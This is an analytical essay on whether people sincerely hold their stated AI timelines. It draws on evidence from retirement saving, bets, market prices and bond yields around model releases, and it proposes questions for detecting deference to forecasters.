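The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to a date they hear from someone else. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were and how much they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

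Reading a forecast made people expect automation only slightly sooner. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally didn't make them more concerned about job losses or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, forecasts did raise concern about unemployment, but still had no effect on policy views. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased concern on its own. The researchers suggest people may have found it more believable than the earlier ones.

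Most participants barely changed their expectations, so many of them probably never accepted the date. That makes this result weak evidence that people accept a date and ignore what follows from it. The combined result is better evidence, since people became more concerned but didn't change their policy views. Even those responses could be consistent, because someone can expect AI to destroy millions of jobs and still think a basic income would make things worse.

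The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a 3-point rise in support for retraining would be hard to tell from chance.

Other experiments give mixed results. In three earlier studies by Zhang, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), learning about workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. But in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in particular occupations were to lose their jobs, and this affected the taxes and government handouts they wanted. Perhaps people draw consequences more readily from a risk to their own occupation than from a date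 for the whole economy. A researcher who says "2030" has to work out for herself what that date would mean for her analysts.

A forecast of job losses by 2030 may also surprise Americans less now than it would have in March 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

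Menon and Zhang's results don't transfer directly to people who work on AI. Their participants read one date from unnamed experts and answered questions a few minutes later. AI researchers choose the dates they state, may have argued about them for years, and can act on them by changing projects or jobs. Colleagues may also think better or worse of them for the date they give, which gives them a motive the participants lacked. A closer test would recruit people who already state a timeline, show them evidence that moves it by several years, and check six months later whether they had changed any plans.

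## What do savings, bets and market prices show about the timelines people hold?

If, as Frank Ramsey thought, the strength of a belief is how far someone will act on it, then how people handle money may help show how strongly they believe their timelines. The psychologist Paul Bloom once heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity in ten years or so. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom suspected that the forecast had no effect on how the professor lived. He may have been right, but people with short timelines often have good reasons to handle money much as everyone else does.

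### People who have stopped saving

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said (Wong, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025; retold in Tangermann, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*). Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he later told the magazine's chief executive he has a 401(k), an American retirement account run through an employer, from his time at Google but hasn't contributed for a decade. He thinks AI is more than 50% likely to cause human extinction within ten years.

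His behaviour fits his forecast, but he stopped paying into his pension around the time he left Google, and people often do that when they change jobs. The main evidence that AI was his reason is that he says so.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into his 401(k) in 2023 either. Tangermann writes that Hendrycks expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires. But in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Hendrycks said he wasn't contributing because he wanted to be able to reach his money in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. People could skip retirement contributions because they expect to need cash in a crisis or because they expect nobody to survive.

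At a London party in 2022, an AI alignment researcher said that everyone at his workplace took only the minimum pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The person who described this on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that their memory of it was only so-so. Several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions, and one suggested that people who work on preventing global catastrophes could think of a pension as a performance bonus.

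Another reader regretted every pension payment they had made. Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video model Sora had just appeared, and the reader explained that their timeline had changed less in its median than in its late tail, which no longer stretched so far. The tail matters more here because a thirty-year-old's pension pays out from about 2060. Its value depends on how likely it is that money will still matter then, and very little on whether the median is 2030 or 2036.

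One forum writer's rule is to multiply what you would otherwise save by the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the time you retire. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and thinks that chance is 30% would save $3,000. The writer's first calculations suggested that the right amount is somewhat higher. People who follow the rule still answer yes when Bloom asks whether they save, so he would learn more by asking how much.

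### Why others keep saving

Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises a Business Insider report on six safety researchers.

| Researcher | Stated risk from AI | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Still saves |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
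| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has stopped saving |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Has changed major personal and professional decisions |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Considers extinction possible | Has changed nothing |

These are estimates of danger, not timelines, but they show how hard it is to infer people's forecasts from their retirement savings. Yampolskiy gives the highest figure, 99.9%, and saves because even a small chance of survival makes financial security important. His figure covers a whole century, so it leaves open how much of the risk comes before he retires. Gleave saves more because he thinks advanced AI could eliminate jobs and make his future income less certain. Mowshowitz saves partly for his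 own and his family's peace of mind.

A young doctor in India gave a fuller version of Gleave's reason in the LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* The doctor expected to be dead before the end of their forties, and thought AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, with money making no difference in either case. The doctor still saved, because money would help if AI put people out of work for years before anything more dramatic happened, though the doctor thought this less likely than not. Others in the thread had changed their habits, including a former early-retirement enthusiast who used to save a very large share of their income and now spent more of it.

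Some people save mostly because of how it makes them feel. The person asking for advice in *Rational retirement plans* couldn't say how likely it was that savings would matter, but wanted "a sense of normalcy" and saw no large downside.

Pension rules can also make saving sensible under almost any AI timeline. Suppose an American employer matches an employee's $1,000 contribution. If she withdraws it all early and pays the usual 10% penalty, she has $1,800 before income tax. She would gain even if she were sure that money would be worthless in five years, as long as the employer's half was hers to keep by then. Forum users have also pointed out that savers with American retirement accounts can often withdraw their own contributions early, that investments can grow tax-free, and that creditors usually can't take the money in a bankruptcy. One thought that a Roth account, which savers pay into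 from taxed income, beats an ordinary savings account even for someone certain the world will end by 2030.

### What an observer can infer from a pension

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker sincerely holds the short timeline she states. Suppose also that 70% of sincere speakers save for retirement and 90% of insincere ones do. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If the observer finds out that she saves, the chance that she is sincere becomes:

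(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 44%

That is a drop of only six points. If she doesn't save, the same calculation uses 30% and 10%, and the chance rises to 75%. With a generous employer, perhaps 97% of sincere speakers and 99% of insincere ones save. Learning that she saves then lowers the observer's estimate only from 50% to 49.5%.

The 70% is the hardest figure to guess, because it depends on how much people change their saving when they really expect a short future. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, reviewed the evidence and found some clear effects. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a LessWrong writer concluded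 from research on terminal diagnoses that patients' spending, apart from medical costs, changes surprisingly little. If that is right, many people who sincerely expect catastrophe will keep their pensions out of habit, and a pension is even weaker evidence than in the example.

### Being paid now to repay later

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they're right, so the sceptic usually pays first. The believer spends the money, then pays back a larger sum on an agreed date if the world hasn't ended.

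Suppose the believer receives $100 now and owes $300 in ten years. With a discount rate of 5%, meaning that she values $1.05 next year as much as $1 today, the $300 is worth 300 / 1.05¹⁰, or about $184 now. If p is the probability that repayment will never matter, because everyone is dead or money has lost its value, she gains on average when:

100 > (1 − p) × 184

So if she accepts, her p should be at least about 46%, assuming she intends to repay and cares only about the money. Someone who enjoys the publicity might accept with a p of 20%.

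Refusing the bet shows much less. If a bank will lend her $100 at 5%, she will owe $163 after ten years, which is $137 less than she would owe the sceptic. If the world ends first, she repays neither. The loan is therefore at least as good however likely she thinks doom is, and someone who is 95% sure of doom should still turn down the bet. The bet is equivalent to borrowing at 11.6% a year, which would only attract someone who can't borrow for less. Many people can't get a ten-year loan at 5% without a house to secure it, so this objection doesn't excuse everyone who refuses, but a critic has to know what credit the believer can get before drawing any conclusion from a refusal.

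The best-known real bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity has survived. This amounts to a loan of about 13 years at 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky discounts the future at 5% a year above inflation, the bet is worth taking if he puts the probability of doom by 2030 above about 6%. If he discounts it at 2%, the probability has to be above 35%. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show that he thought doom by 2030 was very likely, though he may have. The sum is also small enough that both men may have cared more about making a point than about the money.

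In 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against what they supposedly imply for unemployment, economic growth or energy use. Such bets avoid the main difficulty with betting on extinction, because people can settle them while money is still useful. The offer is good evidence of what that user believes, but weaker evidence about the people who didn't accept it. They may not have seen it, or may not have $10,000 to tie up for years. They may also be right about AI but wrong about the date. Someone who bets on catastrophe by 2030 loses if AI makes everyone richer until 2031 and escapes human control in 2032.

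### Should believers short the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has often told people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their view with money, by shorting some markets or going "long volatility". To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. Being long volatility usually means owning options that pay off if prices move a lot. Cowen has sometimes treated people's unwillingness to make such trades as a reason to dismiss their forecasts.

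A short position is useful only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the profit. Suppose someone expects AI to kill everyone in 2030 and shorts $1,000 of shares in 2026. If the shares rise by 15% a year until then, he will have lost about $750 even if his forecast is right. If he used options instead, he would have to keep replacing them as they expired until the market moved.

Many people with short timelines expect such a boom. They think AI companies will earn enormous sums as AGI gets closer, whatever happens afterwards, so the natural investment for them is to buy rather than to short. A computer science student on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to buy shares in companies that would profit from AGI, as a hedge against losing a future job to automation. That is a bet on an early date, though the same shares also appeal to investors who have never thought about AGI and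 are attracted by the companies' profits.

Cowen's challenge is strongest against someone who expects a slow and visible collapse, with investors losing confidence well before the worst happens. Anyone who expects this and has money to invest should be able to explain why none of it is invested on the basis of that forecast. People who expect a boom followed by a sudden catastrophe have good reason not to short the market.

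### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest looking at interest rates, because they should rise whether people expect AI to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people think like this, fewer of them lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. The standard formula is:

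r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ (rho) is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die before it arrives. σ (sigma) measures how much they want to smooth their spending over time, and a higher σ makes interest rates respond more to growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

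Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year bond that paid 2.4% a year less than inflation. The economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the argument further.

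Investors aren't certain of anything, of course, and uncertainty weakens the argument a good deal at long horizons. Suppose that a bond is useless to its owner if transformative AI arrives before it pays out, because she will be either dead or too rich to care. She then values it only for the futures in which AI hasn't arrived. If p is the chance that AI comes first and the bond pays out after h years, she needs a yearly return of (1/(1 − p))^(1/h) − 1 just to break even. If the real rate would otherwise be zero, that gives:

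| Chance that AI arrives first | Real rate on a 10-year bond | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 25.9% | 8.0% |

A typical investor who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would need a 10-year rate above 7%, but at the end of 2022 the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues therefore had good reason to argue that bond prices ruled out the shortest timelines as the general view. But a 10% chance within ten years adds only about one percentage point to the rate, which ageing populations and other influences on saving could easily hide. Over thirty years, even a 50% chance adds little more than two points.

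The economists also compared past real interest rates with later growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They warned that the data points overlap and that they ran no formal tests. None of those countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so the comparison can't show how investors would react if they expected such growth.

A LessWrong reader doubted that people who expect doom would borrow and spend. A card player who is losing should assume that the next cards will be good, because otherwise he loses however he plays, and people may plan for survival in the same way, as Yampolskiy seems to. But a 50% chance of dying first still halves the chance that a saved dollar will be useful, so someone facing those odds should save somewhat less, even if they plan carefully for surviving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative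 AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced treatments that added decades of healthy life, for instance, people might save more now to afford them later, and rates might not rise at all.

### What happened to bond yields when companies released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, although on the simple theory impressive new models should push them up. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

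Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often these gave equally large changes. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the combined p-value was 0.039, so changes this large would be unusual if the releases had no effect. With 30 days on either side it was 0.132, not significant by the usual standards. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time, gave 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows. The result is suggestive, but the longer window leaves real doubt.

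They also used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases. The median date for general AI moved earlier after 17 of them and later after the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 that forecasters seemed to take as signs of faster progress. This makes the result harder to attribute to coincidence, but it also makes it more puzzling that yields fell rather than rose.

In a simple model, the average release made investors either expect consumption to grow about 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly or lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. In the formula above, with σ at 2, taking 0.049 points off g or 0.098 points off ρ lowers r by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be human extinction or the end of scarcity, which an earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls "doom" and "bliss". That version shows that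 bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart, because bonds are useless to their owners in both.

It would be odd if better models made investors less hopeful about growth, and other economists have suggested explanations that don't require this. Gains from AI may go mainly to rich people who save a lot and want safe assets, which would raise bond prices and lower yields. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt the pessimistic reading. In related work, Kung and colleagues argue that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a complication, because yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

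The study supports the claim that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI. It also shows the risk of following the advice to bet on rising rates. When the yield on a 20-year bond with a single final payment falls by 0.1 percentage points, the bond's price rises by about 2%. Someone who had shorted such a bond around a typical release would therefore have lost money, even though the release looked like good evidence for an early date.

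### Whose beliefs are in a price?

Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, roughly, an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth. Suppose that people who own 1% of all wealth see a 90% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and everyone else sees a 5% chance. The weighted average is 5.85%, and the difference from 5% would hardly show in bond prices. So every AI safety researcher could sincerely expect AGI by 2030 without visibly affecting interest rates.

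Market prices therefore don't show whether a particular researcher believes the date she states. They are some evidence of what other people think, and she might give that some weight in her all-things-considered view, as she would with a survey. Unlike survey respondents, investors have money at stake, but most investors have probably spent much less time on AI than she has. A pension fund may also own government bonds mainly because it has to pay pensions on known dates.

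Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. A high price for a chipmaker could reflect hopes that AI will go well, but it can't reflect fears of extinction. Even good news about AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi add that AI companies could become very profitable by replacing workers at a slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth.

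### Choices that do say something

A choice is good evidence of the timeline a person holds when it depends on the date they expect, would leave them worse off if that date is wrong, and has no other good explanation. Paying into a pension to which an employer contributes generously usually meets none of these conditions, and neither does holding Nvidia shares.

Sharon and Anton Korinek's decision not to save for their children's college is closer to a bet on AI timelines. Anton is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI. In 2023, Sharon told Marketplace that their children weren't going to college and that the family was taking an expensive holiday instead of saving for it. The children will reach college age in a known year, and if the Korineks are wrong about AI, they will have to find the money some other way. Sharon described herself as frugal and used to budgeting,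 so carelessness about money doesn't explain the decision well. The Korineks might only think that AI will make degrees worthless, which could happen without AGI, but their choice is hard to explain unless they expect powerful AI soon.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30% of parents who sincerely expect AGI before their children grow up would do this, and 3% of parents who merely say they expect it. An observer who was 50% confident that a parent was sincere would become 91% confident after seeing it. Seeing the parent save for college would lower that confidence only to 42%, because most sincere parents save too. An unusual and costly choice can be strong evidence that someone means what they say, but an ordinary one shows very little, which is why Bloom's question was less revealing than it seemed.

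Even when someone gives up pay or savings because of AI, their choice shows only that they think AI is likely enough to arrive soon to justify the loss. One forum user left Google for a cryptocurrency start-up while giving less than a 20% chance that cryptocurrency would boom, and chose not to save for retirement in their early twenties. They were comfortable with both risks because they were young and had skills that employers wanted. A colleague who gave up the same salary and pension to work on AI safety might be equally comfortable with risk, so their choice wouldn't show that their median date for AI was early.

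Several such choices by the same person aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one, either. Someone who doesn't pay into a pension, takes expensive holidays and ignores their health may be doing all three because they expect AGI by 2030, or because they have always lived that way. In both cases the choices share one cause, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. It would help to know how the person behaved before they had a timeline, and whether their behavior changed when their timeline did.

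## How can you test whether a timeline is held, including your own?

How people use their money seldom shows which date they expect, so asking them usually works better. Nearly everyone will say yes to "Do you really believe 2030?", so that question reveals little. The questions in this section are harder to answer well for someone who has only picked up a year from other people. They begin with what the date means and end with what depends on it.

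### What the date means and where it came from

A good first question is "Which AI do you mean, and by what year do you put its chance at 25%, 50% and 75%?" The milestone has to come first because AI researchers still give much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that in the latest round of their survey, from December 2024, the 50% dates were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. If someone says "2042" but can't tell you which milestone they mean, their forecast can't yet be proved wrong.

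Asking someone for three dates shows whether they have a distribution or only a median. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recommends never summarising researchers' views by the 50% year alone, and prefers to give the years for 20% and 80% probability. The outer dates can also show that someone has copied another person's median. In the distribution that Toby Ord described in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 24% chance to dates after January 2037. A follower who says "2030, give or take two years" is far more certain than Kokotajlo was, and has probably adopted his headline date without his uncertainty.

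Another test is to ask someone where their date came from and how far it would move if that source made its own date ten years later. If they say seven years, and their date is a weighted average of the source's date and their own independent estimate, the source has a weight of about 70%. This can reveal deference that people don't report, such as when someone says "I worked it out myself" but would move their date by eight years if the AI Futures Project moved its date by ten.

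The question must specify that she hasn't yet heard why the source moved. A forecaster who adds ten years has presumably learned something, and anyone sensible would want to know what. If she'd wait to hear the reasons before changing her date, she isn't deferring much. The 70% is rough because her answer is only a guess about what she would do.

People who defer can also say what would make them stop. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests this in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, his November 2025 follow-up to *The problem of graceful deference*. He has no view on whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, but if he had one, he would probably have taken it from an expert in genetics and virology. Evidence that the expert had made visible errors, or had often offered plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong, could then change his mind faster than arguments about the genetics. Someone who follows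 AI Futures might similarly give a good answer without knowing any machine learning, such as "I'd stop if their forecasts for 2027 did worse than a straight line."

### Reasons, and whether the numbers fit together

The next step is to ask the person for the best argument for the date, the best argument against it, and an observation that would change it. The last request matters because people who adopt someone else's estimate often have no model for working out which events should change it, as a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned.

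Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* shows what good answers look like. For an earlier date, he argues that AI may speed up its own development, and he calls the size of this effect one of the biggest blank spots in his model. For a later date, he suggests that AI might be unsuited to some jobs in a way its other weaknesses currently hide, or that a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also admits that part of his case is a feeling that abilities nobody can easily measure are improving about as fast as the measured ones. A reader can infer that his date should move earlier if the computing shortage arrives and progress doesn't slow.

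Yet Alexander mostly defers to AI Futures for the dates. So good answers to this question show that someone understands the subject, but they may still have taken the date from someone else, which is why the question about the source is also necessary.

People can also make up reasons on the spot, and may sincerely believe that these were their reasons all along. If someone cites time horizons, you can test this by asking where their median would go if METR's measurements turned out to be badly wrong. If it wouldn't move, they have some other reason for the date or took it from someone else. This test can miss people who have often argued about timelines, because they have answers ready for all of these questions, including a plausible number of years to move.

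A person can hold a date without being able to explain it. Benson-Tilsen points out that an opinion can be strong, certain and entirely your own even if you can't explain it, and gives the example of not wanting someone to touch you in a particular place. Similarly, an engineer who has used coding models every day for three years may expect AGI soon but only be able to say that "it feels close". She should get a chance to make predictions before anyone decides that she is repeating her colleagues.

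You can check whether a timeline is coherent without asking for reasons. Early in the conversation, you ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and half an hour later you ask for the chance by that year. The two answers should match, but the effect of question wording in the 2023 survey of researchers suggests that they often won't. Adamczewski shows that the median researcher who was asked for a year gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 20 years. The median researcher who was asked for a probability gave only 30% within 20 years, and 50% within 40.

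The gap is sometimes smaller. Researchers asked in how many years there would be a 10% chance that every occupation could be automated gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 50 years gave a median of 10%. AI Impacts (2017), which runs the survey, also got later dates from people doing small paid tasks online when it asked them for a probability. It didn't know which wording gave more reliable answers.

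If someone says "2030" and later gives a 30% chance by 2030, she is answering about as a typical researcher would. The gap suggests her distribution is vague, but it is little evidence about her sincerity. A drop from 50% to 5% is much harder to explain by the wording. Either way, you can show her both answers and ask which one she'd keep. She can usually say why one of them is wrong if she has a worked-out view, but she may have to pick arbitrarily if she has only ever had the number 2030.

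### Next year's predictions, and what depends on the date

Holding a timeline partly means expecting to see certain things, so the most direct test is to ask what someone expects from AI in the next six to twelve months and what would surprise them. Someone whose median is 2028 should expect next year to look quite strange, while they can expect nothing unusual if their median is 2045.

In the survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for the end of 2025. This is some evidence that stated dates go along with real expectations, at least among people who choose to fill in forecasting surveys. But one person's benchmark predictions can't settle whether they believe their timeline, since people like Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can expect the same scores and have very different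 dates for AGI.

It helps to ask for a range that the person is 80% sure of, because then you will both know whether the result should count as a surprise. Some of the 421 forecasters gave such ranges. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, contained the true score, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure. Many forecasters therefore learned that they had been too sure about revenue, which they couldn't have learned from ranges that covered every possible outcome. Being wrong isn't a sign of insincerity, though, since a person can firmly believe a bad forecast.

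A final test is to ask which decision would be different if the time left doubled. In late 2026, doubling would move a 2030 date to about 2034 and a 2045 date to about 2064. A second question is what the person changed when their date last moved. This question is better because a hypothetical change of plan is easy to invent, while colleagues can often confirm a real one. It should be about choices that plausibly depend on the date, which usually rules out pensions.

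Someone can honestly answer "nothing" to both questions, as the university teacher who was already living the life he wanted would. You can check this by asking how far the date would have to move before they did something differently. If neither 2028 nor 2060 would make any difference, the date doesn't affect their choices, and the only remaining test is whether it affects what they expect.

### An adviser who answers "2030"

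Suppose that in December 2026 a student asks his career adviser about a four-year PhD starting in January. She advises against it because her timeline is 2030. He asks what she means by that.

She gives "AI that can do any job you could do from home" a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by 2040. When he asks where she got these dates, she says a forecaster she follows predicts 2029, and she added a year "because these things always slip." He asks what she would say if the forecaster changed to 2039 tomorrow without explaining why. She says probably 2037, because she would assume the forecaster knew something.

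Her best argument is that AI keeps completing longer tasks, and her best counterargument is that the tasks are tidier than real work. She can't think of an observation that would change her mind, and says she would wait to see how the forecaster interpreted any new evidence. After they talk about his grades for a while, he asks how likely this AI is to exist by the end of 2030, and she says 35%. When he reminds her that she said 50% earlier, she says 35% is closer to the truth and that she thinks 2030 was just the number she had.

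She is more definite about the coming year. She expects the research groups that hire her students to advertise fewer junior jobs than in 2026, and would be surprised if they didn't. When the student asks what she'd do if the date were 2034, she says she would go back to recommending PhDs to people who were undecided. She stopped in the spring, when the forecaster moved his date from 2032 to 2029, and began suggesting one-year research posts instead. Nothing else in her life changed, and she hopes to run the advising team by 2036.

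The evidence is mixed on whether she believes the 2030 date. She took most of it from the forecaster and added a year on gut feel. Her own career plans don't take the date into account, but her advice to undecided students does, and that advice changed when the date changed.

These answers are more useful to the student than "2030". By Lawsen's reasoning about PhDs, lowering the chance of AI by the end of 2030 from 50% to 35% means the PhD has to make him only about 1.5 times as effective, rather than twice as effective. He can read the forecaster directly, and should check whether 2029 was for AI that does all remote work or only for AI that automates coding. He can ignore the extra year. He should take her prediction about junior jobs seriously, because she talks to those employers and the forecaster may not.

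### Catching yourself deferring

You can ask yourself the same questions, but it's easy to be lenient. Benson-Tilsen lists some signs that you might be deferring without noticing, and warns that none of them is proof. One is that you directly associate an idea with a person, as when "2030" makes you think of Kokotajlo before any reason for the date. Another is that the claim seems obvious, or like something everyone knows. It's also a sign if you can't recall the evidence or the arguments behind the arguments, or say what the world would look like if the claim were false.

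He also includes feeling nervous about saying the opposite, in case people get angry or think you're stupid, and feeling slightly superior to a newcomer who hasn't heard what informed people believe. A researcher could test for the nervousness by imagining herself saying "probably the 2050s" at lunch. If she worries more about what her colleagues would think than about whether it's true, the date she usually gives may be theirs.

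Benson-Tilsen adds that you can defer to your own old conclusions. Suppose someone spent a month on timelines in 2023, settled on 2035 and has repeated it ever since. By late 2026 they may remember the date but none of the reasons, in which case they are relying on a judgment they made without knowing anything about the last three years.

Several of his tools follow from these signs. Besides naming your sources, he recommends saying that you might be deferring before you explain your view, so that you don't feel obliged to invent a justification. If someone wants to argue, you can refer them to the person you rely on. He also suggests separating your own contribution from what you are passing on. The adviser could have said, "A forecaster I trust says 2029, and the employers I talk to are hiring fewer juniors."

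You can also fall back on a weaker claim that you can defend without deferring to anyone. The adviser doesn't know whether the date is 2030 or 2036, but she may have seen enough to argue that a student starting a PhD now should have a plan for leaving it early. Her advice might not need a date. Benson-Tilsen also describes the people you defer to as stewards of your judgements, meaning you should keep checking how well they have done and can take the judgements back.

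He also recommends sharing your unadjusted probability alongside the adjusted one, which means writing your forecast down before you read anyone else's. If you write 2029, 2035 and 2050 for your 25%, 50% and 75% dates, then change them to 2028, 2032 and 2045 after reading the latest AI Futures update, the update moved your median by three years. Keeping both sets and repeating this every few months lets you see whether your unadjusted dates are also drifting towards AI Futures, and whether you can give a reason for the drift. The record won't be purely your own thinking, since you have been hearing other people's dates for years, but it is much better than relying on memory.

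Predictions about the coming year belong in the same file. Ajeya Cotra registered hers for 2025 in December 2024 and scored them on her blog Planned Obsolescence a year later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that it was useful to register predictions and compare them with what happened. A written record also shows overreactions to news that a forecaster might otherwise forget. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 30% too low among forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% too high among those made afterwards.

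Noticing deference doesn't always end it. Someone Benson-Tilsen had mentored and advised not to defer replied that you can know you're deferring, disapprove of it and do it anyway, because social pressure and funders both push that way. Only people who openly disagree with the group have to be ready to lay out their whole argument from scratch for anyone who asks. The questions in this section could easily make this worse if an organisation puts them only to the colleague who says 2055. It would also learn nothing about everyone who says 2030, so it should ask both, preferably in private.

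### How much evidence there is that the questions work

No study seems to have tested the whole sequence, on timelines or on anything else. The best evidence for part of it comes from research on inflation. *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2011) asked American consumers what inflation they expected over the next twelve months, then had them choose between two investments ten times. Investment A paid less the higher inflation was. Investment B paid a fixed sum, which rose from $100 in the first choice to $550 in the tenth. Someone who expected 4% inflation and cared only about the average payoff would expect $350 from A, so they should switch to B once it paid more. The point at which consumers switched gave a second measure of the inflation they expected, with money at stake.

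People's investment choices generally fitted their stated expectations. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015) ran the survey and the experiment twice, about five months apart, with 734 people completing both rounds. People whose stated expectations had changed tended to change their choices too, in the right direction and by about the right amount. Asking what someone did when their timeline last changed tests for the same thing. The researchers also worried that people might choose investments just to look consistent with their earlier answer, so they put more than 30 other questions in between. This is a good reason to leave a gap between the two halves of the coherence check.

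The people whose choices made the least sense tended to score lower on numeracy and financial literacy. Similarly, someone who gives incoherent dates may believe them but have trouble with probabilities.

This is encouraging, but inflation is an easier case. An official figure settles the question within a year, and everybody in the experiment could expect to be alive to collect their payment. The researchers tested whether people act on their expectations when given an obvious opportunity, and they say they didn't test everyday decisions. A person with an AI timeline has to notice for herself that it affects her choice of PhD. The experiment would transfer best to short-range questions about AI. Researchers could pay people according to the best benchmark score in twelve months and see whether their choices match their stated predictions.

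There is little research on how stable people's timelines are. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers recontacted people who had answered a 2016 survey and could match 49 people's answers three years apart. They believed no one had gone back to the same people for a forecast of AI progress before. Forty-nine pairs are too few to show how much a typical person's date moves without good reason, which you would need to know before reading much into a change.

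Several surveys give the coherence check good support in one respect, by showing that wording changes people's answers. None of them shows that people with inconsistent answers hold their dates less firmly. One-year predictions are easy to score, but the score measures whether a prediction was accurate, not whether the person believed it.

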